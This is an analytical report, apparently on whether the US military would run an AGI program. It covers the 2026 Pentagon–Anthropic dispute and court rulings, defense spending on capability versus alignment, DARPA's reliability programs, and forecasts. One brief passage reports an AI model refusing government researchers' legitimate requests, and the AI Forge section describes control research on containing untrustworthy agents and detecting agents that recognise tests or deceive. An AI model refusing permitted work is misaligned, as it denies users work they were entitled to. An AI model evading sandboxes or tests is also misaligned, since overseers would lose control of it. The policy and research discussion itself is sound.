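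The military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Hegseth told senators the same on 30 April. Neither statement establishes how carefully people checked each suggestion. An officer who spends an hour on a proposed target can catch mistakes that a one-minute review will miss, and a system that proposes hundreds of targets puts officers under pressure to review them quickly. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one would be better evidence of human control than a general assurance.

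### What Anthropic refused

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It separates the facts both sides accepted from the claims they contested.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. While the terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic one of the July 2025 awards and, after an 18-month review, a top secret facility clearance.

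The dispute began in fall 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Between 4 December and 4 March, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the issues by email and exchanged draft contract language.

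Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. On surveillance, the company also made an argument about rights. It said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

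The department replied that an elected government, not a vendor, decides how the military uses its tools within the law. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He later wrote that the armed forces answer to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Fox News reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. On this view, Congress should fill any gaps in the law.

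Michael also objected that no commander could depend on getting exceptions from Anthropic during an operation. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told officials to call in real time for any exception to a prohibition. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational role beyond its usage policy, and Amodei denied ever trying to limit use in an ad hoc way.

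The department's argument about authority is strong, but it leaves open whether the models are reliable. A lawful strike can still hit the wrong building because the model misread an image. Officials could reply that they test models themselves, and the department did evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it. The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the tests, and the department had cut its operational testing staff less than a year earlier.

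### The ultimatum and the ban

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign companies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat, which treated the company as essential rather than dangerous, is more relevant to AGI because legal compulsion is one way the government could take control of a company's training.

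Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the request. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two laws, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove the products within 180 days.

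In a four-page memo explaining the decision, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. That complaint rested on an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

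The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after deployment. It still argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views. Alignment researchers have a similar concern, since nobody can yet reliably find out what training has put into a model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its concern is a better argument for examining every supplier's models than for banning one supplier. Government ownership of a model would not fully solve the problem, because officials would still have to trust the people who trained it.

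Officials still wanted the technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The judge concluded that nobody in the government really feared sabotage. Some officials may instead have feared it but wanted the capability more, in which case mission pressure outweighed even a risk that the department had formally declared unacceptable.

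### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two determinations in separate courts on 9 March. The California judge blocked the measures on 26 March. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the determination before it, saying it would not lightly manage how the department obtained vital AI during an active military conflict. The courts' main rulings came in August and September.

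| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic | No violation |
| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |

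The rulings can coexist because the courts interpreted different laws. The D.C. Circuit's judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit split over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers technology whose design or operation someone may "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage and malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a company manipulates how its model works when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even with "noble intentions", as RedState reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm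 Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Critics sided with her. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

The majority had little evidence of actual failures. In one example, Claude had refused some researchers' requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the California record shows that Anthropic worked promptly to correct the problem. The majority also gave weight to the company's supposed objection to a military operation, although the California judge could not tell from the record whether an Anthropic executive had been asking about reliability, morality or something else. According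 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The majority's reasoning could affect alignment work well beyond this case. Much alignment training consists of teaching a model what to refuse. If the department may exclude a company for this training, companies have a financial reason to sell it models that refuse less, even when a refusal would prevent an accident. The ruling permits such exclusions but does not require them, so a later secretary could prefer the most cautious supplier.

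The punishment may also discourage companies from disclosing faults. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. A supplier that doubts its model's reliability has now seen a company punished after voicing such doubts in public. It might still warn the department privately, but Congress and outside researchers would not learn of the problem.

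Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses this panel too, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies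 may use it.

### The agreements with other companies

On 1 May 2026, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon announced agreements to use other companies' technology on its classified networks. The Washington Examiner reports seven companies but names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Some train frontier models, while others mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

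The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology by the department, which is close to what Anthropic had rejected. Michael said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". That concern was reasonable whichever side was right about the prohibitions, because Claude had previously been the only such model on the classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, called the department's access to these systems "long overdue".

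The agreements support Hegseth's claim that other vendors would accept his terms, but they are weak evidence that those vendors think their models are reliable enough for every lawful use. The vendors signed after seeing how refusing had hurt Anthropic, which told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

"Lawful operational use" might also leave room for safeguards inside the models. Around the time of the ban, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, reportedly with a "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor's contract just after his company lost its own. If the layer limits what the model will do and the department leaves it in place, officials tolerate technical safeguards more readily than a company's contractual prohibitions.

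### Whether the Pentagon plans a model of its own

After this dispute, the Pentagon has an obvious reason to want a model that no company controls. Stanley may have meant such a model when he spoke in November of "sovereign Super Intelligence", but he did not explain the phrase. Since "Super Intelligence" is only the government's new name for AI, he probably meant what other governments call sovereign AI. They sometimes use that term for models that a state trains and owns, but also for models that domestic companies make or that run on computers inside the country. A version of Claude on a US military network would count as sovereign in the looser senses.

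The January strategy suggests that the Defense Department will buy frontier models, since none of the strategy's seven projects involves training one. For computing power, Hegseth planned to draw on "hundreds of billions" of dollars in private investment and on the platform that the Energy Department is building for the Genesis Mission. The closest thing to a purpose-built military model in the court record is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trained for national security users. ExecutiveGov reported in November that the Defense Department planned to add new models to GenAI.mil.

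However, the strategy does not rule out a government model. Hegseth listed models among the foundations the department must build, alongside data and talent, and he put some initiatives in a classified annex. Clearer signs of a training program would be a very large cluster of chips in one place under government control and the hiring of people who have run frontier training.

### Overriding safety limits or rejecting private control

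The department's conduct might mean that it sets safety limits aside when they interfere with a mission, or that it accepts limits but will not let a private company impose them. An AGI program's alignment staff would face very different prospects in the two cases.

Several facts suggest that private control was the real issue. The department worked under Anthropic's prohibitions for about two years without calling them a security risk. Hegseth publicly complained about veto power, and Parnell said the department did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. The contract demand concerned the usage policy, not Claude's alignment training, although the department's lawyers later attacked the company's influence over the model.

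Other facts suggest that weakening safety limits was itself a goal. The strategy treats testing as a barrier, and the new board can waive safety rules that officials themselves wrote. When they announced the ban, neither Trump nor Hegseth answered Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The California judge's findings suggest another motive, anger at public criticism. The department could have changed vendors instead, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. If officials would punish a company for airing its doubts, they might also punish an employee of a government program, who would have less money for lawyers and no other customers. Officials' motives may also have differed, since Michael was still negotiating after Hegseth announced the ban.

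The limits that the department sets when no vendor is involved would be the most useful evidence of what the dispute was about. Under the existing directive on autonomous weapons, officials could bar commercial models from selecting and attacking targets on their own until the models pass realistic tests. If officials enforced that rule against an impatient commander, an objection to private control would better explain the dispute. If they waived the tests or used the models without adequate ones, it would look more like the department was overriding safety.

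The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would also help. It would be reassuring if the board had waived only hiring forms and duplicate paperwork, and not hazard analyses. Investigators could also check whether any new model had missed the 30-day deadline because testers found a fault. If none had, either every model was sound or nobody was willing to delay a faulty one.

The department's response to limits set by Congress is another test of its argument, which rests on elected government. An official who objects only to private control should accept limits that elected lawmakers impose. The department's missed deadline and disputed budget request after the cuts to its testing office are not encouraging. But overwork or disorganization could also explain them, so they are weaker evidence than an open refusal to follow a safety law would be.

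### From buyer to owner

Even if such evidence settled why the department acted as it did, the department might treat a program it owned differently from a company it bought from. If officials mainly resent private control, ownership would resolve that complaint, and they might accept limits from their own engineers that they rejected from a company, much as Navy commanders accept reactor safety decisions from Naval Reactors. If they mainly resent delay, they would no longer have to contend with a company's power to resist. Anthropic could refuse, go to court and keep selling to other customers, but a manager could reassign a government researcher who refused.

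Because the Pentagon buys frontier models, its officials also avoid the decisions that matter most for alignment. When the department deletes a usage clause from a contract, the company's alignment training remains in the model. The Pentagon has never had to choose how much computing power a frontier model's developers should spend on alignment, or whether to stop a training run after a worrying result. Its conduct in 2026 is evidence of how it treats limits on a finished model, and decisions about those limits come later and are easier.

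The department would probably face stronger mission pressure in one respect as the owner of an AGI than as a customer. It could drop Claude because other companies had comparable models. If it had spent years and tens of billions of dollars on one AGI, it would have no substitute, and commanders would object far more to a pause. But its leaders would also have some reason to be careful, because they couldn't blame a supplier if the model failed.

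All this evidence also covers only one group of leaders over about a year, some of it wartime. An AGI program could outlast them by a decade. But its first years would shape its culture most, and Michael would oversee those years if the department soon gave the program to DARPA or the AI office.

The experience of 2026 applies most directly to a program in which a company trains the model under government direction. The company and the department would again bargain over limits, and the department would again have the power to exclude the company from other defense work. The company's alignment researchers would want the contract to let them report a fault to Congress or an outside reviewer without risking that exclusion.

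## How defense research money is divided between capability and alignment

Every year the Pentagon decides how much to spend on drones, computing and research into how AI fails, though it has never set an alignment budget for a frontier model. Its budgets might show whether demand for capability is crowding out alignment work, but they are hard to interpret because most of what people call defense AI spending buys something else.

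### What the fiscal 2026 money buys

The fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for a category the department had never listed separately, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) described the money as an investment in AI and autonomy. The senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* said it was for "autonomy and autonomous systems", which describes the contents better.

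| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aerial vehicles | $9.4 billion |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |
| Software and integration | $1.2 billion |
| AI and automation technologies | About $200 million |

The first four rows add up to about $12 billion, or 90 percent of the total. The $200 million figure comes from a company blog post, *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026), so it needs some caution. It is plausible, since the other rows leave about $156 million of the $13.4 billion unaccounted for, but even that small remainder could pay for many things besides research on general-purpose models.

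The $13.4 billion is also only the amount requested. The fiscal 2026 defense spending act became law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the request Congress funded, because the category had no single line in the budget. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money in 348 places, 62 of them in documents for buying equipment. Finding the enacted total requires tracing each line through the act.

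### The fiscal 2027 request

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a $102.5 billion request for autonomy and AI, far larger than the previous one.

| Line | Request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against them, logistics, training and control software |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Government-owned and contractor-run computing centers, and portable computers for units in the field |
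| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Automation of cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as a refueling drone for the Navy. That brings the total to about $123 billion, nine times the 2026 figure, although the two categories do not match exactly.

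The infrastructure line is the most relevant to AGI. It would replace scattered clusters of chips with shared ones, including what the department calls a "strategic training core". The department has not explained what it would train there. This kind of spending is new for the department. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found that the line's $4.2 billion procurement portion had received no money in either of the two previous years.

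None of the four budget lines is named for alignment or for assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system will behave as intended. They probably still fund some reliability work, which a count based on their names would miss. For example, Drone Dominance includes $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous systems work together, and part of that pays for testing.

Most of the drone money depends on a reconciliation bill (Breaking Defense, 2026), as does the infrastructure money. Even some Republicans disliked using reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service quotes Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, telling Air Force officials in April to put priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental". Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 defense appropriation by August 2026.

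These lines are a better comparison for alignment work than the department's whole research budget, of which alignment would be a tiny share even if the department funded it generously. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) puts the whole budget at $143.3 billion in fiscal 2025, $210.4 billion in 2026 and $343.7 billion in the 2027 request. The 2027 figure also includes about $40.6 billion to strengthen suppliers of things like rare earth metals and rocket motors, which few people would call research.

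### DARPA's reliability programs

DARPA has paid for research on unreliable AI for about a decade. The programs below are examples, not a full list.

| Program | Announced | Aim and method |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2016 | Build models that explain their outputs, and test whether the explanations help users |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | Check machines that learn, both before use and while they operate |
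| GARD | 2019 | Defend models against inputs designed to fool them |
| AI Quantified | 2024 | Find mathematical guarantees of what a model can and cannot do |
| SABER | 2025 | Form a red team that attacks AI systems meant for the battlefield |

Explainable AI ended in 2021. In a retrospective that year, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and that a complicated explanation could make users perform worse. GARD left behind free software and a data set that other researchers can use to test defenses.

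A newer program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions through explicit logical steps that people can check. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that some teams will develop the methods and others will build a software library that lets them work together. The results will be open source. A DARPA notice on high-assurance AI, possibly for the same program, limits each award to $2 million over two phases, including any share the recipient pays.

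The rationale for CLARA fits the theory that military demand can help some kinds of alignment work. Machine learning that nobody can verify is slow to gain acceptance in critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Commanders who want the capability therefore have a reason to pay for assurance.

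Most of these programs deal with models that make mistakes or are deceived by an enemy. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank is dangerous, but it is not pursuing an unintended goal. The older programs also began before today's AI agents existed, so their methods may not transfer to them.

### AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) dates to 23 July 2025, moved DARPA's work closer to alignment. It directs DARPA to lead a technology program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use "where lives are at stake", as Breaking Defense quoted it.

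The agencies launched the resulting program, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, ten months after the plan. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), grew out of a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The agenda sets 15 challenges for universities, five in each of the three areas, and DARPA intends to revise them every six months.

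The first control challenge comes from alignment research and covers two problems. In "goal misspecification", the training objective fails to capture what people want. In "goal misgeneralization", behavior learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA wants models that detect when they are uncertain and pause for human input when the stakes are high.

Another challenge is to contain agents that may not be trustworthy. Researchers are to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do and what information it can pass on. Because checking every action in advance would be too slow, only high-stakes actions might need prior approval, with the rest reviewed afterward. A third challenge is to develop tests that still work on agents able to recognize a test, including probes for deception and estimates of rare catastrophic failures. Ordinary operational testing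 handles these problems worst.

The agenda reflects military needs throughout. The sandboxes must contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and the mechanisms for correcting an agent must not disrupt fast operations. One robustness challenge concerns models that keep learning after deployment, which are harder to test. DARPA holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make it secure. Universities that think the risks are too high would need another sponsor to study the alternative.

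The agenda also defines success mostly as following the operator's intent. Under this definition, a drone that ignores its orders has failed, but there is little guidance on a model that faithfully helps an operator break the law, or on which of two legitimate authorities a model should obey.

DARPA has published much less about money than about research problems. It says it received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities to describe their skills. In June, DARPA announced that a non-profit would run a forum of universities, companies and officials to choose and fund the projects, starting in summer 2026. The program's web page describes the forum as upcoming and lists no awards or budget. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), another company blog post, gives the only figure for project size, $750,000 to $3 million.

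### A rough range

These scraps allow a guess at the scale of defense alignment work, though not a measurement. A narrow count includes only work on models that may pursue unintended goals. Five of AI Forge's challenges fit that description: four on control and one on tracing how agents form goals and plans. If the forum funded one project for each within a year, at Griffin's figures, it would spend

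5 × $0.75 million = $3.75 million to 5 × $3 million = $15 million.

A broad count includes all research on reliability and security. DARPA's average program costs about $16 million a year. If between five and ten of its programs belong in the count, the range is

5 × $16 million = $80 million to 10 × $16 million = $160 million.

| | Assumed spending in a year | Share of DARPA's $4 billion budget | Compared with the $13.4 billion request |
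|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | $3.75–15 million | 0.1–0.4% | 0.03–0.1% |
| Broad count | $80–160 million | 2–4% | 0.6–1.2% |

The last column is a ratio rather than a share, because much of DARPA's research is not included in the $13.4 billion. It also makes alignment look too small, since 90 percent of that request is for vehicles. The broad count equals 6 to 11 percent of the $1.4 billion for software and AI alone.

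Every input to this estimate could be wrong. AI Forge may fund several projects per challenge or none, and NSF may pay for part of them. DARPA's reliability programs may be cheaper than its average program, as the $2 million limit on awards suggests. The program-by-program figures in DARPA's detailed budget documents would be a better basis than an average. Broader budget headings don't help, because DARPA's main project for mathematics and computing combines AI with quantum science and the modeling of complex systems, according to HigherGov, which compiles federal contracting data.

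The count also leaves out the armed services' own laboratories, assurance work inside weapon programs, any computing time that companies give to AI Forge, and classified spending. HigherGov describes classified programs as a significant part of DARPA's advanced technology line, for which the agency requested $1.73 billion in fiscal 2026. That line may include no classified alignment research, but if 5 percent of it did go to such work, the total would rise by about $87 million, several times the top of the narrow range.

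### Civilian agencies and companies

Two civilian safety programs are also far smaller than defense spending on capability. In 2023, NSF and the foundation Open Philanthropy started a $20 million program on safe learning-enabled systems, with first awards totaling $10.9 million. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an alignment research fund of £15 million, about $20 million. The narrow estimate for the Pentagon is lower than either fund, but both cover more than one year of work, so the gap may be small.

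Frontier companies are harder to compare because teaching a chatbot to follow instructions could count as either alignment work or product development, and the choice could change the total many times over. Computing power is a cleaner measure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much. OpenAI had by then dissolved the team.

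That promise is too old to show what companies spend now, but it is a useful warning for anyone designing a Pentagon program. Announcing a percentage in advance doesn't protect alignment work if the same managers can give its chips to the next product. The case also weakens the assumption that alignment work would be safer if it stayed with the companies.

### Whether defense money adds to alignment work

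A defender of the Pentagon can respond that few federal agencies fund such research, so without DARPA's programs it might not be federally funded. DARPA says private industry underfunds these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, called the plan's instruction to DARPA "great to see" and asked for more work that industry neglects, such as research on how AI agents interact. AI Forge later included a challenge on groups of agents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also supported the research and described opaque models as a national security risk.

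The argument is persuasive for universities, which seldom have enough computing power to experiment on frontier models. AI Forge is meant to provide both the computing power and the models, so a few million dollars could support research that the same money would not buy elsewhere. NSF says the control research should also lay the groundwork for human control of "future, more capable AI systems", which no customer is paying for today.

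A new program adds only the research that would not have happened without it. If NSF moves money from its existing safety grants into AI Forge, the total amount of safety research may hardly change. The same is true if a company cuts its own interpretability team because universities are doing the work, or if professors drop other alignment projects to qualify for defense funding. A fair accounting would include what the winning teams were doing the year before and who paid for it.

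The additional money would also help most with the problems military users care about, so an independent civilian funder would still have work to do even if AI Forge succeeded.

### What would show displacement

A low share for alignment does not prove that capability work has displaced it. Drones and data centers cost far more than researchers, so a program could fund every alignment request and still spend 99 percent of its money on hardware. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to alignment. If Congress approved the whole fiscal 2027 request and DARPA's reliability spending stayed at $160 million, the ratio would fall from 1.2 percent to about 0.13 percent.

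A constant share of funding can also hide a loss of alignment work. Suppose an agency spends $20 million on alignment and $180 million on capability, then cuts both by half. Alignment keeps its 10 percent share but loses half its researchers. To detect crowding out, an investigator needs to know how much alignment work would have been done without the extra demand for capability. The investigator can't learn this from a single year's budget.

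The closest thing to a trend in the public figures is the fall in the department's operational testing account, from $336.1 million to $112.4 million over the years covered by its latest research budget, while the research total rose steeply. This pattern would appear if other research were crowding out testing. However, operational testing is not alignment research, and Hegseth, who considered much of the testing office's work redundant, might have cut it even if the research budget had been flat.

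Better data would cover at least several years and use the same definition of alignment in each. For each program, the department could report the money requested, enacted and spent, along with staff hours and computing time, which can fall even when the budget holds steady. Auditors could track midyear transfers against the baseline that the department sends to Congress after each spending act. In Strategic Computing, managers protected the prototype machines and cut the tools for understanding them, which only a line-by-line comparison could show.

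The dispute over fiscal 2027 could provide such evidence. If Congress provides the drone and infrastructure money, investigators could compare reliability teams that share staff and computers with the expanding programs against teams that do not. If only the first group worked fewer hours or delivered fewer results, that would be good evidence that the expanding programs displace reliability work. If both groups grew, that would support the view that military demand for capability can also increase alignment research.

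## What forecasters expect and what interviewed experts recommend

No budget line specifies who would own a US AGI program, so forecasters rely on judgment. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked 11 people whether the government would lead the first successful AGI project and whether the armed forces would control it. The same year Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a research fellow, interviewed specialists about how to make a government project safe.

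### The 2025 forecasting workshop

Six of the participants were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts' former employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two major AI companies. The group met online for three hours. They made forecasts alone, read each other's reasons, studied data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. The organizers averaged the final answers and did not ask for a consensus because they thought it would give a false sense of certainty.

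*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts that assume a US developer builds the first AIR-10 system, which makes AI research ten times faster, by the end of 2035. Participants estimated the chance that the developer would be a government-led project, in which officials control the decision to train the model and acquire it once it is finished. Assuming such a project, they then estimated the chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would make most of the project's decisions about training and deployment.

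| | All 11 | Policy experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | 34% | 40% | 28% |
| The military or an intelligence agency controls it, given such a project | 46% | 53% | 40% |
| Both (the two figures multiplied) | 16% | 21% | 11% |

The last row implies about a one-in-six chance that a military or intelligence project builds the first AIR-10 system. This figure is approximate because it is the product of two group averages rather than the average of each person's own product.

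Participants were very unsure of the main figure. Each gave a range that they were 90 percent confident contained the estimate an ideal forecaster would make with all the available information. On average, the ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent.

The 34 percent is divided among five kinds of project: 14 points for a consortium of laboratories, 9 for a single willing contractor, 4 for a government laboratory, 4 for a company that the government nationalizes partway through, and 3 for a company under legal compulsion. Four participants thought government laboratories were too far behind in computing power and especially in talent. Four said officials' reluctance to choose a winner among the companies made a consortium more likely, and two said it made a single contractor less likely.

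These figures measure the chance that a government program builds AIR-10 first, not the chance that a government AGI program will ever exist. They exclude a Pentagon program that finished second and a purchase of AIR-10 after a company had built it. Some participants expected officials to overlook AIR-10, which might look undramatic from outside, and to act only when AI reached a more alarming level.

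### Why history suggests more military control

The organizers had also classified 35 past US innovations by who developed them. The government led 23 percent of the AI developments, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies and 57 percent of the technologies with both helpful and harmful uses. Its share was 63 percent for ambitious science and engineering projects and higher for megaprojects. A statistical tool that gave the five groups equal weight estimated the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59 percent, with a range of 21 to 88 percent. Eight participants raised their forecasts because of these data, but most did not change them much.

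For military or intelligence control, a simple average of the groups gives 77 percent, compared with the participants' 46 percent. The participants never saw the 77 percent figure because the organizers had not yet sorted the cases by military and civilian control. On the main question, participants who had seen the historical data still ended up 25 points below it. The same gap here would have put their answer at about 52 percent.

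Participants gave several reasons to expect military control. Four said national security would be the government's main motive for building the system, so a security agency would be the natural place for it. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget and the bipartisan support for defense spending. One pointed to DARPA's experience with new technology.

The main alternative to the Defense Department was the Energy Department. One participant noted that it has more high-performance computing than the Pentagon and more experience with some kinds of private partnership, through its national laboratories. Others thought a military project would look bad, might exclude the foreign researchers leading companies depend on, or would come together too quickly for the normal chain of command. Two participants disagreed about who would be in charge if the Pentagon helped a project at an Energy Department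 site.

The Energy Department's lead in computing is only a limited reason to choose it over the Defense Department, because both are far behind the frontier companies and either would need new data centers or a company's existing ones. That lead might disappear if Congress funded the Defense Department's $46 billion infrastructure request. The Defense Department would find it harder to match the Energy Department's experience with contractor-run laboratories.

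The historical figure of 77 percent is probably too high. The armed forces dominated federal research during World War II and the early Cold War, and Congress did not create the Energy Department until 1977. One participant pointed out that the government has led fewer technology projects since the Cold War. A chance of about one half seems more reasonable, but this is a rough estimate.

The panel had only eleven people, and the policy experts' averages come from just five of them. The 46 percent figure also covers the military and intelligence agencies together, which makes it less useful for judging the Pentagon. Half of the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community belong to the Defense Department, but the CIA does not, so the Pentagon's own chance must be somewhat lower. The workshop's questions did not cover whether DARPA, the AI office or a new entity would run a Pentagon project.

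### Forecasts and events since the workshop

The participants gave their views before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, observed that the dispute brought the question of nationalizing AI companies into public view. Five participants had thought legal compulsion would become more likely if an adversary developed very advanced AI. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act over contract terms, without any such breakthrough, which makes 3 percent look a little low for compulsion. But he never carried out the threat, and he wanted an existing model without restrictions, not a new one.

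The dispute may have made a voluntary project less likely. Participants had suggested that safety-focused companies would want a government contract to influence the speed of development and the precautions. Anthropic had a contract, pressed for two precautions and lost the department as a customer. Its researchers and others who watched the dispute might now prefer to work for the Energy Department. Four participants had also expected AIR-10 to arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project, and by late 2026 the government had not publicly started one.

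Newer forecasts cover different questions. In November 2025, 82 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 percent chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. By June 2026, a prediction market put the chance of government control before 2030 at 40 percent, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyzes such markets. The difference might reflect the events of early 2026, but the market also covered an extra year and had different participants. Neither forecast specifies which agency would be in control or requires that agency to build AGI.

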